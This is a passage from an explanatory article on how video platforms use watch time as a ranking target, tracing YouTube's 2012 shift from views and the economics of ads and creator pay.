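# Watch time as the target of video recommendation: what it measures, what it misses, and how creators and viewers respond

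## What a recommender optimises and what watch time stands for

A video recommender is software that selects and orders the videos a person sees on a service such as YouTube, TikTok or Instagram. It fills the home page, the suggestions beside a playing video and the feed of short clips that continues as long as the viewer keeps swiping. YouTube says its recommendations drive more viewing than channel subscriptions or search.

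A recommender estimates how a particular person would respond to each video it might show, and puts the videos with the best estimates first. Since YouTube changed its ranking in 2012, many platforms have given the most weight to watch time, the seconds or minutes a person spends playing a video. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told creators in 2025 that watch time, likes and sends (forwarding a video to someone) matter most for ranking there, as Social Media Today reported. Platforms value watch time mostly because it is supposed to indicate that they are earning money and that the viewer is getting something out of watching.

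### From millions of videos to a screenful

No platform can run its most detailed model on every video at every visit. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, must answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each within half a second, according to its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Engineers therefore split the work into stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system with two. Candidate generation cuts the library down to a few hundred videos using fairly coarse information, such as what people with similar viewing histories have watched. Ranking then scores each candidate with a second model that uses hundreds of facts about the viewer and the video, and the highest-scoring videos appear on the screen. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the paper at length and adds commentary for people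 who make videos.

On the short-video platform used to test *GoalRank* (2025), which has over half a billion daily users, the first stage picks 120 candidates from tens of millions of videos and the second selects six of them to show. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates a platform that draws candidates from creators the viewer follows, the videos spreading fastest across the platform, and videos whose content resembles the viewer's known interests. A last pass thins out repeated creators and inserts advertisements. YouTube has added a pre-ranking step between the two stages, and Kuaishou has replaced the whole chain with a single generative model for about a quarter of its requests.

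Whatever the architecture, something has to define a high score. The target variable is the quantity that engineers train a model to predict and build the ranking to raise. In 2016 YouTube's was, in the main, expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of a video or its thumbnail to one person. TikTok mixes several predictions. An internal document that the New York Times obtained in 2021 contained a formula, which Gizmodo reprinted and which the document itself called highly simplified:

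*score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)*

Models use data to predict each P, the probability of an action, and E(playtime), the playing time. Each V is the value the company chooses to assign to the action, based on what it wants from the platform. TikTok (2023) has disclosed a little about its weights, including that finishing a longer video counts for more than living in the same country as the creator.

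The viewer then plays some of the videos, abandons others and swipes past the rest, and the platform records these responses as training data for the next version of the model, creating a feedback loop. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube candidate generator that trains on roughly 250 million examples every day, while the older model beside it trains on several billion. A system trained only on responses to its own recommendations would learn nothing about videos it never shows. In 2016, YouTube's engineers addressed this by training on every watch, including plays of videos embedded on other websites, so that a video people had found elsewhere could still become a candidate for recommendation.

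Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) point out in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that a recommendation to one person affects what creators find worth making, and so what the system can later offer everyone else. They argue that most recommenders in use ignore this and optimise each person's recommendations separately and over a short horizon.

### Revenue, welfare and the number in between

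A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that matters but cannot be measured directly or in time. Watch time is a proxy for both the platform's revenue and viewer welfare, meaning how much better or worse off the viewing leaves a person. It is a proxy for revenue because more time on a service usually means more advertisements served, as TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* explains. YouTube openly linked watch time to welfare in 2012, when it wrote that more watching was a sign of happier viewers. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) treats that statement as a textbook case of a proxy. Revenue and welfare can easily diverge, because a platform still shows advertisements during an hour that a viewer regrets and earns next to nothing from a one-minute clip that helps someone fix a dripping tap.

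A company quickly learns what an advertisement on a given view earned, but it still needs a proxy for revenue. Many views carry no advertisement, and a viewer who keeps coming back for months brings in more than any single view does. That later revenue arrives far too late to label today's impression, and nobody can say which of several hundred videos earned it. It is also unclear which revenue to count. According to Ben Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind*, the TikTok document listed four goals: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. *What Makes TikTok Tick* reports that the main aim was more daily active users. The company expected to gain them through time spent and repeat visits, so watch time was linked to revenue only indirectly, through the number of daily users.

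Welfare is even harder to measure. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers on YouTube's short-video feed, starts from the premise that a recommender cannot observe preference and can only infer it from behaviour. Likes, dislikes and survey answers come closer to what viewers think, but they are scarce, and the people who answer surveys are not a random sample. On the paper's accuracy measure, random guessing would score about the share of impressions that draw a dislike. The models score between 0.0035 and 0.0054, so well under one impression in a hundred must draw a dislike. Viewers also may not know until the next morning whether their evening was well spent.

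Even if every viewer answered every survey immediately, the platform would still have to decide what to ask. In *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, Tiantian He (2025) of Kuaishou acknowledges that no single signal fully captures user satisfaction. The OneRec report states that the objectives behind a "good" recommendation are not well defined, and Kuaishou balances hundreds of them. Watch time avoids the practical difficulties of surveys because every play produces a figure within minutes, in the same unit for every viewer.

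YouTube no longer presents watch time as sufficient. Its help pages give long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal, and it says it uses surveys to understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". In a leaflet, YouTube separates appeal (do people click?), engagement (how long do they watch?) and satisfaction (do they like it, and what do they answer in surveys?), and lists a different measurement for each.

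### Four invented videos

An example with made-up numbers shows how much such measurements can differ. Suppose a platform shows each of four videos 100 times. Video A has a tempting but misleading thumbnail. Video B is a ten-minute ramble that people leave running. Video C is a product review that advertisers pay well to appear on. Video D is the clip about the dripping tap.

| Per 100 impressions (invented) | A | B | C | D |
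|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | **20** | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Seconds watched per click | 30 | 600 | 240 | 60 |
| Total watch time, seconds | 600 | **4,800** | 1,440 | 540 |
| Advertising revenue, cents | 8 | 6.4 | **18** | 4.5 |
| Watchers who later call it worthwhile | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Worthwhile views | 2 | 2 | 3 | **8.1** |

A ranks first by clicks, B by watch time, C by revenue and D by worthwhile views. Watch time is supposed to stand for revenue and worthwhile views, but ranking by it does badly on both. B has eight times A's total watch time but earns less, because it brings in 0.08 cents a minute and A brings in 0.8. D, which has by far the most satisfied viewers, ranks last by watch time.

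The bottom row isn't neutral either, because it counts a satisfying minute and a satisfying ten minutes as equal. If the platform counted worthwhile minutes, and if satisfied viewers stayed as long as the others, B would again rank first with 20, ahead of C with 12 and D with 8.1. Mixing the measures, as TikTok's formula does, still requires the company to choose the weights. If each second of watching earns one point and each worthwhile view earns a fixed bonus, D overtakes B only once the bonus passes about 700 points, which makes one viewer's later approval count as much as nearly twelve minutes of viewing. Viewing data cannot show whether that weight is right.

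Real systems produce the same kind of disagreement. When He and colleagues compared the videos found by their new candidate generator with those from the existing one, the click rate on long videos was 1.42 times as high, but watch time per view was only 0.72 times as high. People watched a larger fraction of each video (1.32 times), so the new picks must have been much shorter. Multiplying the first two figures, with each click counted as one view, gives a watch time per impression about 1.02 times the old level. The new generator would look much better to an engineer judging by clicks, worse to one judging by watch time per view, and almost unchanged to one using YouTube's 2016 target, watch time per impression.

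### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about central banks' attempts to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had moved reliably with it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The slogan covers several distinct failures. *Embedded Agency* (2019) follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in counting four mechanisms, but three broader categories are enough for video.

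Watch time may never have been perfectly correlated with the goal it stands for, even before anyone ranked videos by it. Chang and colleagues imagine three people who watch the same long video to the end. One then scrolls on, one presses like and one presses dislike, but their watch times are identical. A short watch is also ambiguous, because the viewer may have been bored or may have got what they came for. The model built for YouTube's short videos gives each impression one score for consumption and another for whether the reaction was positive or negative. Impressions that drew likes and those that drew dislikes had nearly the same consumption scores, but their reaction scores differed by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations. The comparison covers only the minority of viewers who press either button, but for them the amount of watching carried almost no information about whether they were pleased.

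A proxy can be informative across ordinary videos but misleading among the highest scores, which is where a recommender operates when it keeps six videos out of tens of millions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a video ten points above average on M will be, on average, five points above average on G. Selecting on M still helps in this case, though the gain in G is smaller than the gain in M. But if ξ has a much heavier tail than G, very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of G. An extremely high score is then most likely due to a very large discrepancy, and M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's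 law* (2025) treats correlation as only a first check and also examines how the expected value of G changes as the threshold on M rises. Whether watch time has such heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question.

Drawing on YouTube's experience, Covington, Adams and Sargin wrote, in passages that Tubefilter quotes, that ranking by click-through rate often promotes deceptive videos that viewers do not finish. A click is a reasonable sign of interest across the whole library, but among the most-clicked videos it is often a sign of a good thumbnail, like video A's. This can happen without anyone making a new video.

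The remaining failure is that creators change their behaviour because the measure has become the target. The Tubefilter commentary is an example. Its author, Matt Gielen, runs an agency that builds audiences for YouTube channels. Five months after Google's engineers presented their paper, he explained it to publishers so that they could make "better choices about what content they create for the platform". He stressed thumbnails and titles that attract clicks and videos that keep people watching. In 2025 Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also advised creators to pay close attention to their average watch time. Neither example shows how much the videos changed. But where creators follow such advice, a correlation between watch time and satisfaction that a platform estimated on last year's uploads may not hold for this year's, and adding another signal gives creators another target.

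It can be hard to tell from outside the company which failure is occurring. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer whom Thomas and Uminsky cite, has argued that the watch-time target rewarded conspiracy theories, because a viewer who comes to believe that the rest of the media is lying stays on YouTube. The ranking may have selected conspiracy videos that already existed, or creators may have made more of them because they spread widely. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what people uploaded before and after the target changed, as well as what the recommender showed.

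## 2005 to 2012: from counting views to counting viewing time

YouTube opened in 2005 and for its first seven years measured its success mainly in views. In January 2012, it said it was getting 4 billion views a day, up 30 percent in eight months.

YouTube's recommendations were also designed to maximise views. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who took charge of the company's search and recommendations in 2011, told Shubhi Tandon of the magazine *Businessworld* that it launched a machine-learning system for this purpose that year. Views rose a lot, but when the team looked at whole sessions, some of those with the most views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. In one, a man searched for a boxing match. The top result had a thumbnail of the fight, but the video was someone talking about it. He gave up within a minute and clicked through four such videos before he found the real footage. That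 session counted as five views, while accurate search results would have produced one. Nobody had designed the system to mislead people, but making it harder for them to find what they wanted raised the view count.

### The reply girls

The best-known beneficiaries of this ranking were the "reply girls", roughly a dozen young women (plus some automated accounts) whose videos flooded YouTube's suggestions in late 2011 and early 2012. Anyone could then upload a video as a formal response to another, and YouTube weighted responses heavily when choosing what to suggest beside the original. A reply girl would pick a video that was becoming popular and upload a short, often aimless comment on it as a response. She would add tags, the keywords YouTube used to judge which videos were related, and a thumbnail of herself in a low-cut top. Tagging the video and posting it as a response got it into the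 suggestions, and clicks on the thumbnail kept it there.

Most viewers left the reply girls' videos within seconds, according to Eördögh's Daily Dot article *YouTube seeks to shut down reply girls*, but their views had already counted. Even disliking a video could help it, because YouTube apparently treated a dislike as engagement. Sources put the women's earnings at between a few thousand dollars and $10,000 a month, Eördögh reported in *YouTube's traffic still affected by the Reply Girls*.

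On 1 March 2012 a YouTube spokesman said that the company was treating the reply girls as spam, Eördögh wrote in *The end is nigh for YouTube's reply girls*. Goodrow told WNYC Studios soon afterwards that the new ranking was a broader change that his team had been working on since the previous year. An email he sent to YouTube's leaders in September 2011, with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time", supports his account. Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, reproduce part of the email in *Stretch*, their chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*.

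### March to October 2012

YouTube changed its suggestions first. Its March 2012 post, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. Time watched would now be the leading indicator, though clicks would still count. Eördögh dates the launch of the new ranking to 14 March, and Goodrow dates it to 15 March.

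YouTube explained the change more fully five months later, in an August post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time* by Eric Meyerson, who ran its marketing communications with creators. It ran the post again on its UK creator blog on 6 September. In October YouTube began giving creators detailed reports on viewing time, and a day later it extended the change to search.

Tubefilter (2012) welcomed the search change. A 20-minute episode of a *Halo* series had about 1.5 million fewer views than a six-second clip of a man running into a wall, but the episode would now rank much higher. The writer considered the episode more rewarding, and many people would agree. However, the clip cannot earn more than six seconds per play, no matter how much people enjoy it. This is an early case of what engineers now call duration bias, the distortion that arises because a video's length limits how long anyone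 can watch it.

Some creators noticed the March change within days. Alejandra Gaitan, the most prominent reply girl, told Eördögh that her videos now stayed in the suggestions for one to five hours, down from a day or two. They may have lasted that long because YouTube needed some hours of early viewing to detect that people were leaving. Her views per video fell from hundreds of thousands to about a thousand at best. Traffic also changed for creators with no connection to the reply girls. Kaleb Nation reported a loss of at least 15 percent, and Joe Penna reported a gain of 15 percent. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that Goodrow remembered a caller who had quit his job to make videos, which Goodrow considered misleading, and now could not pay his mortgage.

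### Fewer views, longer views

Goodrow says that views fell by almost 20 percent in a single day. Published accounts contradict one another about what happened to total viewing time. MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012), a summary of an Ad Age article, reported that viewing time had risen 57 percent, to more than 61 billion minutes in March. The next day, Softpedia (2012) reported that total viewing time had fallen. YouTube wrote in August that viewing time had increased immediately.

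The monthly reports of Comscore (2012), a company that measures internet audiences, explain most of the contradiction. They cover home and work use of Google's video sites, mainly YouTube, in the United States. Multiplying the number of viewers by the average minutes per viewer gives the total viewing time.

| Month | Views, billions | Total minutes, billions | Minutes per view |
|---|---|---|---|
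| March 2011 | not comparable | 39.5 | – |
| January 2012 | 18.6 | 68.2 | 3.7 |
| March 2012 | 15.7 | 62.0 | 3.9 |
| April 2012 | 17.0 | 68.6 | 4.0 |
| May 2012 | 17.6 | 70.2 | 4.0 |
| March 2013 | 12.8 | 61.1 | 4.8 |

The 57 percent is the rise in viewing time from March 2011, when Comscore also counted viewing at universities, to March 2012. The new ranking cannot explain this rise, because it was in place for only about half of March 2012. By Comscore's figures, viewing time was already higher in January 2012 than in March. Softpedia was therefore right that viewing time had fallen since January, and Ad Age was right that it had risen over the year, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the ranking.

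Much of the fall in views also came before the change went live. Ad Age reported a drop of 28 percent since December, but Comscore had already recorded a decline to 16.7 billion views in February, partly because February is a short month. YouTube had been experimenting with its suggestions and redesigning the site, so earlier tests may have contributed.

After the change, Comscore's figures show time recovering to 68.6 billion minutes in April and 70.2 billion in May. May was only 3 percent above January, so the recovery is weak evidence of YouTube's immediate increase. In March 2013, Comscore's figure for total time was slightly lower than a year earlier, on 19 percent fewer views. Ordinary swings were large enough to hide a moderate effect in either direction. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* shows American viewers averaging 378 minutes in September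 2011, 525 in July 2012 and 419 in September 2012.

The increase in time per view is much better supported. Softpedia reported 3.95 minutes, up from 2.96 in March 2011. Business Insider later misreported this one-minute increase as a rise from one minute. Only YouTube could reliably determine whether the new ranking increased total viewing. The American figures cover roughly a quarter of the 4 billion hours a month that it reported worldwide, and the company could run A/B tests, randomised experiments in which some users get a changed system and the rest keep the old one. It described its experimental results for the search change as "less clicking, more watching" but gave no numbers.

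### Goodrow's argument

In making the case for the new target, Goodrow told Tandon that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, YouTube must be providing them with more value. In the book chapter, he describes a circle in which satisfied viewers watch more, more watching brings in more advertising, and the advertising attracts more creators, whose videos bring in more viewers. Meyerson told creators that more time watching meant a more engaged audience and more revenue for them.

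Time is scarce, but it is an assumption that the time viewers spend on a video measures its value to them. Choosing to watch shows at most that a viewer expected, at that moment, to get something worth the time. That expectation can be wrong, and the value of an hour varies, since a bored teenager can spare one much more easily than a parent with a deadline.

Goodrow's favourite example is a search for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it precisely in a minute. Another runs for ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not teach the viewer to tie one. Engineers from Google Search wanted to put the short video first. Goodrow wanted the long one first because YouTube's job was to keep people "engaged and hanging out with us". He adds that viewers are "by definition" happier watching even two minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video, but this assumes what he needed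 to show. If time matters to the viewer, a video that does the job in one minute saves them nine. The argument works much better for comedy and music, where watching is the whole point, than for instructions.

On WNYC he compared the new ranking to a camera shop. A salesperson usually tells you which model sells best, he said, but it would be better if customers came back and reported how much they liked the camera. A recommender needs that kind of feedback, but watch time is closer to a record of how long each customer used the camera.

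Goodrow did have good evidence against using views as the measure. The boxing session shows that a high view count can come from a frustrated viewer, but it doesn't show that someone who has a long session is satisfied.

In 2011, YouTube showed advertisements only before videos, so fewer starts meant fewer advertisements, and Goodrow expected the change to cost the company a significant amount of money at first. Longer viewing would increase revenue only once YouTube sold more advertising during that time, as it later did.

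### Sessions, short videos and padding

YouTube's stated aim was longer sessions. Meyerson wrote that the system now favoured suggestions that increased total viewing, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". A video that people watch for eight minutes before leaving the site earns more watch time itself than one they watch for three minutes before going on to twelve minutes of other videos. The second should still rank higher, because it contributes to a fifteen-minute session. A clip that answers a viewer's question, so that they leave the site, does badly on this measure. The ranking model that YouTube's engineers described in 2016 had a narrower target, the watch time expected from a single impression, so the published aim and the working system may not have matched exactly.

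Some creators told YouTube that they were already making shorter videos to raise completion, the share of a video that people watch. Meyerson replied that this would not help, because YouTube was optimising for the whole viewing session. Others were making longer videos, expecting people to watch more minutes if more were available. He warned them that it is harder to hold an audience through a longer video, and gave the example of a comedy sketch that drags on.

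The first warning follows directly from the target, while the second is much weaker. Padding a video reduces watch time if it drives enough people away, but a creator who stretches a four-minute video to eight and keeps most of the audience gains watch time and, by Goodrow's bow-tie reasoning, deserves to. Meyerson's wording allowed for this, since he said only that longer videos would not *necessarily* produce more watch time.

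### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 YouTube's leaders used the new measure to set a company goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Wojcicki and Goodrow call this a tenfold increase, but YouTube had reported 4 billion hours a month in August, which would make the increase seven- or eightfold. Efrati noted in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* that the goal was equivalent to about 20 percent of the time people spent watching television.

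Daily viewing time is the number of people who watch that day multiplied by the average time each of them spends watching. Wojcicki saw more room for growth in attracting more viewers than in getting teenage boys to watch twice as much. The distinction matters for viewer welfare, because a billion hours could come from many people watching a little or from fewer people watching a lot, and either would meet the target equally well.

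YouTube was behind schedule on its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day when Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in February 2014. Viewing reached about 300 million hours a day by the end of that year and 500 million by mid-2015, according to Business Insider. In 2016 engineers found around 150 improvements, some of which raised watch time by as little as 0.2 percent. Even if each had been that small, they would have compounded to about 35 percent. YouTube passed a billion hours a day over a weekend that autumn, and Goodrow announced it in *You know what's cool?* in February 2017.

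Goodrow writes that during those four years his team "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". It did accept some losses in watch time. When YouTube stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, such as one with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove, watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks. The company kept the policy, and within three months watch time in the affected group had risen above its old level. In February 2026, a lawyer questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal at a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. He answered, "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). The tabloid decision gives his answer some support, but the chapter he co-wrote describes a company that put viewing time ahead of nearly everything else.

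### Abandoned videos and regretted ones

The 2012 change dealt with much of the problem that prompted it. When a viewer clicks on a misleading thumbnail and leaves after ten seconds, a system that ranks by viewing time counts only those ten seconds and pushes the video down. Goodrow says that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear, which fits with Gaitan's lost traffic and the longer average view. But by the end of April 2012 the Daily Dot was reporting that the reply girls were back, and they lost their route into the suggestions for good only when YouTube abolished video responses the following year. YouTube later added surveys and other signs of satisfaction to its recommendations, partly because viewers were still complaining about clickbait.

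An hour of viewing adds the same amount to watch time whether or not the viewer later regrets it. Wojcicki raises this problem in the chapter, asking which of two videos, each watched for ten minutes, makes the viewer happier.

The tabloid videos suggest that total watch time can reflect some regret. If people who regret their viewing come back less often, the loss will eventually show up in the total, provided the company waits months for the result instead of rejecting the change after three weeks. This works only when regret changes behaviour, because someone who regrets watching every night but keeps coming back looks, in the viewing data, like one of YouTube's most satisfied viewers.

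## From 2012: viewing time, advertising revenue and longer videos

As Goodrow recognised, more watch time did not guarantee YouTube more revenue. What an hour of viewing earns depends on how many ads the viewer sees in it and what advertisers pay for each:

*advertising revenue = hours watched × ads per hour × price per ad*

Watch time measures only the hours viewed, while advertising revenue also depends on how many ads are shown and what advertisers pay for them. Suppose viewers spend 1,000 hours on a one-hour meditation recording and another 1,000 hours on a ten-minute video about choosing a mortgage, and that everyone watches to the end. The meditation has a single ad at the start, since interruptions would ruin it, and advertisers pay $3 per thousand showings, so its 1,000 plays earn $3. The mortgage video has one ad at the start and one in the middle, and banks pay $9 per thousand showings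 to reach people who are about to borrow. Its 6,000 plays show 12,000 ads and earn $108, which is 36 times as much for the same watch time.

Ad load is the amount of advertising per hour or per video. If every ad runs before a video, longer views reduce the ad load per hour. The average American view grew by about a minute in the year to March 2012, so an hour of viewing went from about 20 video starts to about 15, with a quarter fewer chances to show an ad. Mid-rolls, the ad breaks in the middle of a video, remove that limit.

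Ad load can vary more than price. Lam (2024), in *Advertising-funded Attention Markets and Antitrust*, collected data on 3.5 million videos from 10,107 English-language YouTube channels with more than a million subscribers. Advertisers paid an average of $3.37 per thousand for the ads that YouTube placed, and the averages for entertainment, technology and politics were within 18 cents of one another. But the average entertainment channel had mid-roll ads in 49 percent of its videos, compared with 21 percent for the average technology channel. Sponsor messages, which creators read out, brought in about $23 per thousand views. Creators arrange most of these deals directly with the sponsor, outside YouTube's advertising system, so an hour of viewing can earn a creator a lot while earning YouTube little.

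### The cost of another advertisement

Viewers mostly dislike advertising, so more of it can reduce the hours they watch. Lam estimates that one more mid-roll ad reduces a video's views by about 14 percent and that a sponsor message reduces them by about 11 percent.

Creators decide which videos carry ads, so a simple comparison of videos with and without them would mislead. Lam used a YouTube rule that allows mid-rolls only in videos of a minimum length, which was ten minutes until July 2020 and has been eight minutes since. A video just under the minimum should resemble one just over it in everything but the ads. Many creators stretch their videos past the minimum, which would bias the comparison, so Lam kept only channels with similar numbers of videos on each side. One was BBC News, where the news largely determines how long a video is.

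The 14 percent estimate comes from 9,102 videos within 30 seconds of the line, and it depends heavily on the width of that window. The estimated loss is 23 percent within 60 seconds, 8 percent within 20 seconds, and under 4 percent within 10 seconds, where it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Estimates from the narrower windows are noisier because they use fewer videos, but those videos are the most similar to each other, so 14 percent may well be too high.

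It is also unclear how a mid-roll ad would reduce views. YouTube counts a view after 30 seconds, usually before any mid-roll has played, so someone who leaves when the ad starts has already been counted. The loss would have to be indirect, perhaps because the recommender shows the video to fewer people once others have abandoned it, or because regular viewers learn to expect interruptions and stay away. The estimate also leaves out any minutes lost among people who started watching.

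For sponsor messages, Lam used month-to-month changes in sponsors' spending, which should have little to do with how well any one video would do. Lam takes the smaller loss from sponsor messages as evidence that viewers mind them less than YouTube's own ads. However, the two main estimates differ by only about one standard error, so the difference could easily be chance.

A platform may profit from showing more ads even if it loses 14 percent of its views as a result. Going from one ad per view to two would double the ads on each remaining view, so revenue would rise by 72 percent if ad prices stayed the same. If each further ad reduced views by another 14 percent, revenue would peak at seven ads per view, though Lam's data cannot show what effect a seventh ad would have.

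The best evidence on how ads affect audiences over the long run comes from audio. Between June 2014 and April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising and kept them there for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that each additional ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1 percent. A 1 percent increase in ad load reduced listening by about 0.02 percent at the start and 0.07 percent by the end, and the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. The paper suggests that listeners need time to notice a change in advertising and that their habits adjust slowly.

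Most of the lost listening came from people using Pandora on fewer days or leaving altogether. Only about 18 percent came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. A company that measured only the length of each visit would have missed most of the loss, and one that stopped the experiment after a month would have underestimated it by a factor of three.

Few companies wait much longer than that. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists, mostly from online platforms, who said experiments typically last between three days and three months. They agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction, but that the effects of ad load can keep changing after two months. They also warned that short-run revenue may be a poor guide to long-run revenue where a platform can raise short-run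 revenue by reducing engagement.

Still, more advertising was probably profitable for Pandora, even in the long run. The group with the heaviest ad load heard 84 percent more ads per hour than the group with the lightest and listened about 4.5 percent less, so it heard roughly 75 percent more ads in total. This total is approximate because the listening figure includes some ad-free hours. The large increase in supply might also have lowered the price of each ad. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in search advertising, where extra ad slots raised revenue per user by up to 43 percent but made people use the search feature less.

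The heavier ad loads also led more Pandora listeners to pay for the ad-free version, then $4.99 a month, so a service that sells both ads and subscriptions can profit from annoying its listeners. *Personalized Versioning* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2023) describes a later experiment on seven million listeners, in which subscriptions settled at their new level in under six months, while listening took more than a year. It calculates that Pandora could raise its subscription profits by 7 percent, with no loss of advertising profit, by setting each listener's ad load individually. Consumer welfare, inferred from a model of how listeners choose between hearing ads, paying and leaving, would fall by an average of 2 percent.

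### When viewers pay by the month

On a service funded entirely by subscriptions, a person who pays $15 a month brings in $15 whether they watch for five hours or fifty. An extra hour of viewing adds revenue only if it makes them less likely to cancel.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much Netflix's recommender adds to the use of the service. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees and the sixth was a paid contractor. The paper defines engagement as the probability that a person plays anything on a given day, counting a play once it passes a set number of minutes. Under this measure, unlike watch time, watching one episode in an evening counts the same as watching five.

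The study covered the viewing of about two million American Netflix subscribers over 35 days in early 2025, with roughly 7,000 films and series available. Its model predicts what each person will choose from their viewing history, and adds a bonus to a title when it appears among that person's recommendations. Because Netflix recommends titles people were likely to watch anyway, the researchers estimated the bonus by comparing people who looked similar in the recommender's data but saw different titles. These differences arise partly because Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn from the results. The researchers then checked the model against an experiment that made some categories more prominent and others less so, with about a million people in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch.

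Simulations with this model estimated the effect of replacing the recommender with simpler ones. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 percent, and showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12 percent. A basic version of matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used about ten years earlier to infer tastes from patterns in what people watch, would reduce it by 4 percent. By these estimates, the older method already provided two thirds of the current recommender's advantage over a popularity list. Both the popularity list and the older method would also concentrate viewing on far fewer titles. According to the paper, the losses are probably underestimates, because the model assumes that people would trust worse recommendations as much as they trust the current ones.

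Showing a title to an average viewer roughly triples the chance that they play it, but this effect accounts for only 7 percent of the gap between how often people play a title Netflix recommends to them and how often the average viewer plays it unprompted. About 51 percent of that gap arises because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch, and 42 percent because those people also respond more strongly to the recommendation. Moderately popular titles benefit most.

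None of these figures is an estimate of revenue or welfare. A 12 percent fall in engagement would not mean 12 percent fewer subscribers, and the authors rely on other research to link engagement to retention, meaning whether people stay with the service. They write that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but decline to say how much viewers gain. In their model, a recommendation makes a title more likely to be chosen, but the reason is left unspecified. A recommendation that tells someone about a film they will love could therefore raise engagement by the same amount as one that keeps them watching when they would otherwise have gone to bed.

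### How creators earn from viewing

YouTube pays video creators part of its advertising revenue. Lam puts their share at 55 percent, but the dollar figures in the same sentence, $14.5 billion out of $29 billion a year, come to 50 percent. The 55 percent is YouTube's standard rate for ads on longer videos.

Watch time is only a proxy for advertising revenue, but it is the direct basis for paying creators from YouTube Premium, the ad-free subscription. YouTube divides the creators' part of the fees according to how much subscribers watch, so a creator earns the same for a minute of a meditation recording as for a minute of a mortgage video.

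In February 2023, YouTube introduced a revenue pool for Shorts, its short vertical videos. It adds up the revenue from ads in the Shorts feed, sets some aside for music rights, and allocates the rest to creators by their share of views. Creators keep 45 percent of their allocation. A ten-second clip therefore earns as much per view as a fifty-second one, so creators gain nothing directly from making a clip longer. TikTok, by contrast, introduced a payment programme in 2023 that covered only videos longer than a minute.

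YouTube's ad rules also change at set video lengths. According to YouTube's *Manage mid-roll ad breaks in long videos*, a video must currently be at least eight minutes long to have mid-roll ads. YouTube can show two ads back to back once a video reaches five minutes, and it puts still-image ads beside videos of two to eight minutes. Lengthening a video from 7:50 to 8:00 therefore allows mid-rolls, but adding another ten seconds makes almost no difference.

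Creators only propose places for mid-roll ads, and YouTube decides which to fill for each viewer. YouTube's *Mid-roll ads updates explained*, written for creators ahead of changes in May 2025, acknowledges that filling every slot could be very disruptive. It also says that, in experiments, creators who combined their own slots with automatic ones earned 5 percent more on average.

### The ten-minute rule and the November 2015 tool

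When the minimum was ten minutes, a shorter video could have one ad break and a longer one could have any number. Many creators did not know this, because the option appeared only as a small box in the settings of videos that were long enough. In November 2015 YouTube launched a tool that always showed the option and let creators drag ad breaks along a timeline.

Anna Kerkhof, an economist at the ifo Institute in Munich, used the launch to study what creators do when they discover that they can run more advertising. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) starts from a list of all active German channels and keeps those whose median video was shorter than ten minutes before the tool appeared. The main analysis covers 10,599 channels that carried ads and about a million videos they uploaded between January 2013 and January 2017. The *Economic Journal* published the study in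 2024.

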